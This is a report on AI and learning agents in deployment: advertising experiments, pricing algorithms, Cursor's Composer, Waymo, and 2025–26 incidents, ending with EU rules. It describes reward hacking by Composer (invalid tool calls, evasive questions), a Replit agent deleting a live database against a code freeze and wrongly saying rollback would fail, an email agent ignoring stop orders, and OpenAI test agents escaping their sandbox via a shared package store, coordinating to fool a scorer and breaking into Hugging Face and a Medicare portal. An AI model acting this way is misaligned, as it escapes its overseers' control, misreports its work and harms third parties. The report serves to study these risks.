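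Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorised. They built the tasks from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and added pressures to overstep, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower. But they counted only the oversteps listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

The tasks were also short, at most five minutes each, and each started afresh, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent that oversteps once without being corrected becomes more likely to do it again. Serval's wrong count persisted until something outside the model corrected it, but a count is much simpler than a sense of what one is allowed to do. Running the same tasks one after another with a lasting memory would be a reasonable first test.

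## Field experiments and observation of systems in use

Laboratory experiments often use simulated users and last minutes or hours. A company with millions of customers can instead give different versions of its system to randomly chosen groups and compare how the groups behave. Most of these trials, called A/B tests, run for days or weeks. A few companies have run them long enough to compare early results with later ones.

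### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

Pandora's free service interrupts music with advertisements. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyse an experiment that the company ran on almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. It varied the number of interruptions per hour (three, four or six) and the number of advertisements in each (one, two, or alternating between one and two). Each of the nine combinations went to 1% of listeners, and another 10% stayed on the usual schedule as a control group. Each listener kept the same schedule throughout.

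Listeners heard fewer advertisements than these schedules allowed, because Pandora could not sell every slot and the experiment changed only the mobile apps. The group with the lightest schedule heard about 2.7 per hour and the group with the heaviest heard about 5.0, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

The schedules followed fixed rules and did not learn, but the listeners gradually changed in response to them. The experiment is therefore a version of the restrain-or-push problem with real people.

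| Effect of 1% more advertisements | At the start | After 21 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hours listened | −0.02% | −0.070% |
| Days on which people listened | −0.025% | −0.076% |

The effect grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues estimate that a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. In the final month, the heaviest group listened 2.9% less than the control group, and the lightest group listened 1.8% more.

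Most of the lost listening came from people using Pandora less often. About 40% came from people who did not listen at all that month, and 42% from people who listened on fewer days. Only 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service, so a test that measured only the length of a visit would have missed most of the loss.

A brief test would have led Pandora to underestimate the loss of listening, but not necessarily to make the wrong decision. The group with the most advertisements heard 38% more per hour than the control group. After the 2.9% fall in listening, its total was still roughly 34% higher. A test that detected only a third of that fall would have put the increase at 37%. Looking further ahead made the gain only a little smaller here, whereas it reversed the choice in the restrain-or-push example.

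The number of advertisements heard does not measure profit, because heavier advertising also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription, and listeners who left might otherwise have stayed for years. The researchers' agreement with Pandora kept them from discussing what the company should do.

They also tried to estimate the same effects without the random assignment, from ordinary differences in how much advertising people heard. Some estimates were badly biased, and one suggested that more advertising reduces subscriptions, when the experiment showed that it increases them. The bias arose because advertisers pay to reach some ages and cities more than others, and those groups also differ in how much they listen. Records of past sepsis treatment decisions have the same weakness, but nobody has an experiment to compare them with.

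*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. As before, listening took over a year to settle, but subscriptions took less than six months. A test can therefore be long enough to measure one outcome but too short to measure another.

### How Google measured what its users had learned

Google had a related worry that people who keep seeing poor search ads may learn to ignore all advertisements, which its researchers call ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect.

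A longer A/B test does not fully solve the problem of measuring changes in users' habits. Over several months, the immediate effect of a change to the system also varies with the season and with other updates, and this variation can easily hide a small change in habits. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to address this problem.

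One way to detect an experiment's lasting effects on users is to treat both groups identically once it ends. Suppose one group sees two advertisements per page for three months while another sees four, and then both see two. If the second group now clicks less often, its past experience must be the reason, because both groups now see the same page. In decision-process terms, both groups now receive the same action, so any difference between them reflects a difference in state.

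This method produces no result until the test ends. The second method adds another group, chosen afresh each day from users who normally see the old version. This group and the long-term group both see the new version that day, but only the long-term group has had months to get used to it. The researchers can compare the two groups daily to follow the change in habits as it happens.

Researchers at Google tested ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, covering about the same fraction of the remaining distance in each period. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the advertisements people saw. Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. They had very little data for the model because each data point came from a study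 that usually lasted about three months. The researchers found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

On smartphones the long-term effects were strong, and Google cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut benefited both users and the business. They warn that short tests might suggest that more advertisements bring in more money, which they think is wrong in the long run. All three worked in Google's search advertising group and their post gives no revenue figures, so outsiders can't check the business claim. But Google depends on advertising revenue, so it presumably wouldn't have made this cut without believing the result.

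Both companies could limit a mistake to a small share of users and then stop the experiment. But they measured only the people who took part. Hohnhold and colleagues point out that randomly assigning users is a poor way to measure how advertisers or website owners react. If a new ranking rule affects 1% of searches, few advertisers will change their behaviour, but many may if it affects every search.

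### German petrol stations

Reactions of this kind are the main issue when competing businesses adopt learning systems. German petrol stations began using pricing software widely in 2017. The software learns from past prices and sales, sets new prices and learns again from the results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) cites developers as saying that most of their customers let it run without human intervention. These agents therefore learn while in use, in surroundings that include other learning agents.

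Pricing agents had already learned to keep prices high in simulations. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether this happens in a real market, using price records from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change in real time since 2013.

Nobody had published a list of stations using the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. For each station, they looked for the week of the most abrupt change in each of four measures: how often it changed its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017, when the software was becoming widely available.

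In an earlier version of the study (2021), which used slightly different signs, stations whose pricing frequency changed abruptly went from about six price changes a day to nine. Among stations whose reaction time changed, the average delay before responding to a rival fell from 64 minutes to 54.

Before 2017, adopters also tended to be in denser areas and have more competitors than other stations, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the software with the effect of location. The researchers therefore used the share of stations in the same brand that had adopted to predict whether a station would adopt. A head office may subsidise software or train staff for all its stations, which makes adoption more likely for reasons unrelated to local trade. The method works only if the head office did not change anything else about pricing at the same time.

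The estimates rose as the study went through successive versions.

| Version | Rise in margins after adoption | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9% | 28% |
| 2021 working paper | 9% | 38% |
| Accepted version, 2023 | about 15% | almost 40% |

The margin is the pump price minus the wholesale price, after taxes. The small markets had two stations in the first two versions and two or three in the last. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still cites the oldest figures and attributes the 28% to two-station markets in general, although Assad had found it only where both stations adopted.

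In the 2021 version, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre and pump prices by 4 cents per litre where both stations adopted. Neither rose where only one of the two adopted. The average margin also did not rise significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode.

Margins also didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, so a six-month trial would have shown no problem. A trial at one station whose competitor set prices by hand might not have shown one however long it lasted.

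### Did the software learn to collude?

Stations without competitors gained little or nothing on average from the software. Better prediction of costs and demand should have helped them too, so it seems unlikely that this alone explains the higher margins. These stations' highest prices fell by about 1.2 cents per litre, possibly because the software avoided setting prices above the most profitable level.

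The researchers may also have misidentified some adopters, because a station reacting to a rival's new software could look as if it had bought the software itself. If this were common, adopters should usually come in pairs, but in about 390 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets only one station ever qualified as an adopter. Both stations qualified in only about 100 markets, so the largest estimate is based on a small part of the data. In about 30 of those markets, both qualified in the same month, as they might if one had been misidentified. Excluding these 30 markets hardly changed the results.

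Competing algorithms can raise prices without colluding or learning. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can do so even in a competitive equilibrium. If a station's rival will match any price cut almost immediately, the cut will attract few new customers, so the station has less reason to make it.

The delay is the best evidence that learning mattered, because a fixed rule for matching prices should have an effect as soon as both stations use it. Changes in the stations' behaviour are also consistent with learning. Where both had adopted the software, each became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. An algorithm that met such responses would learn that undercutting is unprofitable. But over a year, a supplier could also have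 revised its software or station managers could have changed its settings, and the price records would not show either.

Two competing stations may also have bought the same program, in which case the supplier could have coordinated their prices. The data do not show which program each station used. Clark and Ershov, two of the study's four authors, say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved. There is good evidence that margins rose where all the competitors adopted such programs, but weaker evidence that the programs taught themselves to collude.

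Motorists pay the same whatever the explanation, but it matters a great deal to regulators, because competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between companies and here there may have been none. For each station the software was working well, since profits went up, but its reward did not include customers' losses.

### A coding model that learns from its users

Pricing software suppliers disclose little about how their systems learn. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool built around language models, described more openly how it updates its own model, Composer. Programmers use the current version, and the company turns their responses, such as keeping the model's edits or sending a dissatisfied reply, into rewards. It then trains a new version on these rewards, tests it and releases it. Cursor says the whole cycle takes about five hours.

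Composer is updated at intervals, but they are so short that a programmer may use two versions in one working day. Cursor, the company that develops Composer, reports that in A/B tests the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by about 2%, dissatisfied replies fell by about 3%, and the model responded about 10% faster.

Cursor also described two ways in which the model earned reward without doing what the company wanted. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and at first the company discarded any example with an invalid call. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose that a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded attempt scores 0. A task with a 30% chance of success then scores −0.4 on average, so the model does better by making an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

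The other behaviour, asking clarifying questions, was harder to recognise as a fault because the theorems about mentors recommend asking for help. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model could avoid a penalty by not editing. It began asking questions when an edit looked risky, and the number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward. The model had learned to ask because asking avoided the risk of a low score, not because the user's answer would help.

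Cursor argues that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, because people trying to get work done notice when a tool stops working. This is a fair point about broken tool calls and missing edits, but it is less convincing for harms that appear slowly. An edit can stay in a program for weeks and still make it harder to maintain a year later. Pandora needed more than a year to measure the full effect of a few extra advertisements, and in that time a company releasing a new version every five hours could release more than 1,700 versions.

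### Deployments that worked

Many companies use reinforcement learning without known disasters. Rawat's survey covers systems that recommend content, bid for advertising space, set prices, manage stock and control physical equipment. Rawat also warns that these methods are sensitive to small design choices and can settle on a poor policy with no sign that anything is wrong. In Facebook's notification system, a bad policy might annoy some users for a day before the next round of training. Errors like that do little harm, and the company soon sees them in its data.

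Cooling a data centre is a more demanding case, because overheating can damage equipment. In 2018 Google said it had given a learned system direct control of the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different settings would affect energy use and chooses the best setting that meets the safety limits. The plant's own controller checks each instruction before carrying it out. The operators can take back control at any time, which returns the plant to its ordinary rules. Google reported energy savings of about 12% at first and about 30% after several months of further learning.

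The system had many opportunities to correct small mistakes, and it could not choose a setting outside the engineers' limits. The best policy might sometimes lie outside those limits, so Google accepted a smaller saving in return for knowing the range of actions the system could take.

A mistake by one of the robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, can kill someone. A comparison led by Waymo's own researchers, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The cars had about 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than the researchers estimated for human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re, which used liability claims instead of crash reports, found about 90% fewer bodily injury claims over some 25 million miles.

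The estimates for human drivers involve some judgement, because people don't report every minor crash, and Waymo chose where and when its cars would operate. But serious injuries are hard to overlook, and the insurance data come from a different source. The results are strong evidence that an automated system can make a very long series of dangerous decisions more safely than people do.

Waymo reached this record in stages. It first tested its cars with employees behind the wheel, then opened driverless rides to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain. It later expanded to San Francisco and Los Angeles, and began offering public rides on freeways only in late 2025. At each new stage, most of the situations the cars met were familiar from the stage before. A car that can't decide what to do can ask a remote worker for advice, or pull over and stop.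 Stopping is a better fallback for a car than for an aeroplane, but a stopped car can still block a fire engine.

These successes show that acting repeatedly does not necessarily make a system dangerous. A fast feedback loop can carry an error forward, as when the bank repeatedly raised its forecasts, but it can also give engineers many chances to notice the error while it is still small. The successes do not show that learning agents are safe in general. The companies chose problems where they could measure results quickly or restrict what the system did, and they had more reason to publish projects that worked than ones that failed.

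### What a clean record says about rare disasters

A record without catastrophes can only rule out risks high enough that a catastrophe would probably have happened by now. If a system completes $n$ independent uses without a catastrophe, the risk per use could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence.

| Uses without a catastrophe | Highest plausible risk per use | Catastrophes in the next 10 million uses at that risk |
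|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |

The real risk may be far lower, but the record alone is not enough to establish that, because even ten million uses without a catastrophe are compatible with three catastrophes in the next ten million.

Waymo's record on serious injuries is informative because human drivers cause enough of them for a comparison. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about an even chance of driving 57 million miles without one. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could conclude from the mileage alone that its death rate was below average. Evidence about less serious crashes helps, since fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths. Disasters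 that have no common, milder form do not provide this kind of indirect evidence.

The calculation also assumes that future uses will be like past ones. A new release may behave differently from the version that produced the record, and an agent with a lasting memory can change without a release. Cars that run the same software also share its faults, so a fault in a new release can make every car in the fleet misread the same kind of unusual junction on the same day, whereas a human driver who misreads one endangers only the people nearby. Fifty million miles of separate, ordinary driving provide little information about how likely such a fleet-wide failure is.

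## Reports of individual incidents in 2025 and 2026

A record without disasters puts an upper bound on how often they could plausibly happen, but reports of cases in which something went wrong are more useful for learning how one would unfold. Each of the five incidents below has an account from someone directly involved. From these accounts, one can usually tell which early step went wrong, what later steps built on it, how long people took to notice, what they could undo, and whether the system was learning.

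### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The first mistake was in training, where OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

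The tests before release did not catch this. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in an A/B test liked the model, but the training had partly rewarded users' approval, so this was poor evidence that the reward was a good one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the measurements were positive.

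By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI staff could tell that something was wrong with GPT-4o. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The rollback could not undo the effects of advice that people had already followed. Because GPT-4o was updated at intervals, users' ratings could affect only later versions.

OpenAI admitted in its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Each rating covers only one answer, so it can miss harm from constant agreement that may build up over weeks. Training on ratings had already produced manipulative models in experiments with simulated users. But a single flattering answer can also be bad advice, and OpenAI's account includes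 no measurements of how users changed, so the case is better evidence of a badly chosen reward than of harm that accumulates.

### The Replit agent's wrong answer about recovery

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building a program with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should not change anything.

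Lemkin evidently found out while still working with the agent, because it then told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier saved version, would not work. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces a post of 18 July in which he wrote that the agent had been wrong and the rollback did work.

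The deletion itself is weak evidence about the risks of sequential decision making, because any script with access to the live data could have done the same, and programmers have done it by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, explained it in terms of the agent's access rather than anything it had learned, and announced that development databases would be automatically separated from live ones.

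If Lemkin had believed the agent's answer about the rollback, he might have given up on data that he could still restore. A reversible error is as bad as a permanent one if people think they can't undo it, and Lemkin first heard whether he could undo this one from the agent that had made it.

### An instruction lost from a long inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had an agent called OpenClaw running on a Mac mini. In February 2026 she asked it to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same setup had been working well on a small trial inbox.

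Her real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, so during a long task the agent's software replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary, a step called compaction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes Yue's screenshots and quotes a post in which she explains that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent then went on clearing the inbox without waiting for her approval.

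At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01 and twice more by 6:03. She had noticed the problem very quickly, but her messages from the phone had no effect. The agent kept issuing commands to delete email until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

*Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent removed more than 200 of Yue's emails. One command in the screenshots refers to moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue could probably have restored them.

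The trial inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the trial's success did not show what would happen in the larger, real inbox. Serval's small model similarly lost count when someone added irrelevant text. Yue was not certain that compaction was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her saying that she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed one.

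OpenClaw does not retrain the language model it uses, but it keeps a lasting memory. 3DTested's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director* reports that, after wiping the inbox, the agent edited its own memory file, whose contents survive compaction. In that limited sense, it was learning while in use.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws in a given program. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

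A technical report by OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in May. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from linked files that it could not open without internet access. The agent tried to get around the block through a shared store of software packages, one of the few services it could reach. It failed, but it happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that was missing a different file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using information from these notes to reach the internet.

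Training also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during one of the training runs for the model that led the break-in.

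Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI's report gives the dates.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | By early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know how much the board mattered |
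| 27 June | An alert, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff let the run continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of the package store | OpenAI took the store offline, closed the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and, on 20 July, informed Hugging Face |

On 8 July, about a day after the repairs, agents found another way to leave notes in the store and another route to the internet. Some of these agents ran on a model that was trained while the first message board was in operation.

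Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents went on to use the new board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. One agent posted login details it had found in public, and hundreds of others built on discoveries like this. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

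Impossible tasks were again a major factor. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join in when it let them reason for longer.

The two reports differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents searching online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and his co-authors conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. Keeping the answers off the internet would remove only the first motive.

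Nobody at OpenAI stopped the break-in. Activity fell sharply on 12 July because many runs had ended, including those of the agents that coordinated the attack, and because the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 69 days after the first note, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen login details and learned that it had already replaced two of them in response to the breach.

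Much of the damage was repairable. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. However, replacing passwords could not undo the agents' copying of four private code repositories.

Ending the runs did not restore the original situation either, because the package store kept what the agents had put there. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain control of it.

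The May agents were in training, so their model was learning. In July, OpenAI was evaluating models that were already trained, but the message board served as shared memory, so an agent could benefit from the experience of agents that had finished before it.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, caused by a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", and points out that the agents ran without the usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments, the standing instructions and software that its customers use made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. This is a good reason not to expect a similar incident with a customer's agent, although the figure is OpenAI's own. It is less reassuring about the period before release, because a company then has to find out what its model can do without those safeguards.

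### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

The break-in led OpenAI to search its records for similar behaviour, and it found an earlier case in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that a minister released in November 2026.

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then used a security flaw to get into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access.

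Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent and that the agent had found a way around those blocks. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which also describes the portal as outdated.

The intrusion was small, but the government learned of it only after a long delay. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Albanese said an investigation would look into why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports.

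Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's models were being trained when they accessed government sites. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying this happened "during internal training and evaluation". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) mentions only evaluation. If the models were being trained, a successful break-in could have earned a reward and made another more likely.

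### Sequential harm and ordinary security failures

Most of these cases also involved a weakness that would be dangerous with any software.

| Case | Weakness in permissions or isolation | What acting over many steps added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None, since the harm came from the model's answers | Possibly a gradual effect on users |
| Replit | The agent could change live data | A wrong answer that could have prevented recovery |
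| OpenClaw | The agent could delete email when its job was only to suggest | The instruction to wait disappeared as the task grew |
| Hugging Face | Agents shared a package store and a login for it | Agents built on earlier discoveries and found new routes |
| Medicare | The portal had a security flaw, and the agent could reach it | The agent kept trying after it was refused |

Poor isolation almost fully explains another incident. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, quotes OpenAI's account of a test run by Irregular, an outside security company. The model was supposed to attack a fictional website, but Irregular had mistakenly connected the test to the internet, and a real website had the same name as the fictional one. The model treated the real site as part of the test and attacked it. An ordinary attack program with the same target and internet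 connection would also have attacked the real site.

Tighter permissions would have prevented the harm in several of the other cases. If the OpenClaw agent had been able to read Yue's email but not delete it, it would still have lost her instruction, but her inbox would have stayed intact. A security engineer could reasonably conclude that these are familiar problems that people already know how to solve.

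The Hugging Face case is the hardest to explain in this way. When engineers close the gap that let a faulty program cause a problem, the problem normally stops. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about, but by 8 July agents had found others. The security principles are not new, since a determined human intruder would also have kept looking, but companies don't usually have to treat the software they are testing as an intruder. The Medicare agent showed the same persistence on a smaller scale. With better luck or more time, agents might also have found a way past stricter permissions.

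### What incident reports leave out

None of these cases shows how often such incidents happen, because nobody counts the uneventful runs. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues comes closest to giving a rate. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those experiments, and about 1,200 of them, or between 1% and 6%, joined the message board. But those agents had reduced safeguards and were taking a test full of impossible tasks, so the rate can't be applied to other uses.

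The known break-ins are very few compared with the "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" that OpenAI's later review covered. But many of those runs presumably gave an agent no chance to break into anything, and outsiders don't know what share of the real cases the review would have caught. The count also depends on which companies search their records, because a company that never searched would appear to have had no incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only because it went back through old records. Anthropic told the same Australian inquiry that a review of its records had found no unauthorised contact with the country's government systems.

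The prominence of the person affected also influences which cases become known. Lemkin runs a business community and Yue held a senior safety job at Meta, so their posts attracted more attention than most people's would. Incident databases then repeat errors from the early coverage. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", in text that the site labels as AI-generated, although Lemkin got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the OpenClaw agent only as having tried to delete emails, and its editors created the entry almost four months after the event.

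The first account of an incident can also understate its extent. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Ten days later, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported that the company had found more affected organisations than it had first announced.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. Wijk and his co-authors took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand complete transcripts, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They did not investigate the events in training or check OpenAI's own report. The claim that training rewarded the agents for probing their surroundings therefore depends on OpenAI's analysis alone, and this claim matters most for judging the risks of learning. According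 to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to examine whether specific training runs caused such behaviour, and expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Incident reports also miss harms that have no obvious beginning, such as Pandora's gradual loss of listeners or the rise in German petrol margins. No single event, such as a lost database or an intrusion, revealed these changes, which could be detected only with a control group or years of price records.

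## What is required of those who deploy learning agents

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for systems whose outputs change their own later inputs. The rule will not apply before December 2027, and it covers few of the agents in the 2025 and 2026 incidents. Other laws determine who pays when a product learns something dangerous after it is sold, or let a manufacturer agree on changes with a regulator in advance. Beyond that, people depend mostly on developers' voluntary precautions.

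### Feedback loops in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI that protects people's safety inside regulated products. Paragraph 4, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, applies to high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain.

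Under this rule, the bank whose forecasts added to defaults would have to look for that feedback loop and limit it, perhaps by estimating how many defaults its own charges cause. The rule therefore covers both errors that accumulate and systems that influence their own data.

However, if courts take "biased" to mean inaccurate, the rule will not cover loops that have stabilised. By the time the bank's forecast settled, it had doubled the number of defaults, but a statistician would no longer call it biased. The rule also leaves out frozen agents, even one that wears out its users as the restrain-or-push service did. For frozen agents, developers have only a more general duty, in the same paragraph, to make systems resilient to errors that arise from contact with people or other systems.

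Article 15 does not specify whether an agent with fixed weights and a lasting memory "continues to learn". The purpose of the rule suggests that such an agent does, because its behaviour changes. But the developer could argue that the model is still the one that passed the assessment.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies other legal shortcomings in these provisions and interprets them as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance. That interpretation applies more naturally to a robot that breaks down than to a harmful feedback loop, which need not disrupt performance. The German pricing software, for example, performed better by its own measure as motorists paid more.

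In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own safety rules, so a factory robot that learns may never come under Article 15 directly.

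Systems already on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is awkward for learning systems. Suppose a lender releases a credit model in November 2027 that learns from each loan. By 2032 it may behave very differently, but if nobody has redesigned it, the lender could argue that the high-risk duties still do not apply.

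The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, calls this monitoring key to handling systems that continue to learn. The same recital, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says developers should also report serious incidents, such as deaths and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties partly make up for the weakness of tests before release. But incident reporting misses gradual harms like those at Pandora and the German petrol stations, and the Act does not class music services or petrol pricing as high-risk uses.

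### Who answers for behaviour learned after sale

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) sets the rules on compensation for defective products, including software. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

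A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, published by the Council of the European Union, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

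A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates counts as control. Suppose a robot lawnmower learns to cut closer to a path and, a year after its sale, injures a child. If the manufacturer could still update the mower, it cannot escape liability by proving that the mower was safe when it was sold.

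| What happened after the sale | Who is normally liable for a resulting defect |
|---|---|
| The product learned dangerous behaviour while the manufacturer could still update it | The manufacturer |
| An update from the manufacturer introduced the defect | The manufacturer |
| The manufacturer failed to supply a necessary safety update | The manufacturer |
| The owner ignored a safety update that would have prevented the harm | The manufacturer's liability may be reduced or excluded |
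| Another company substantially changed the product without the manufacturer's consent and sold it | The other company, as manufacturer of the changed product |

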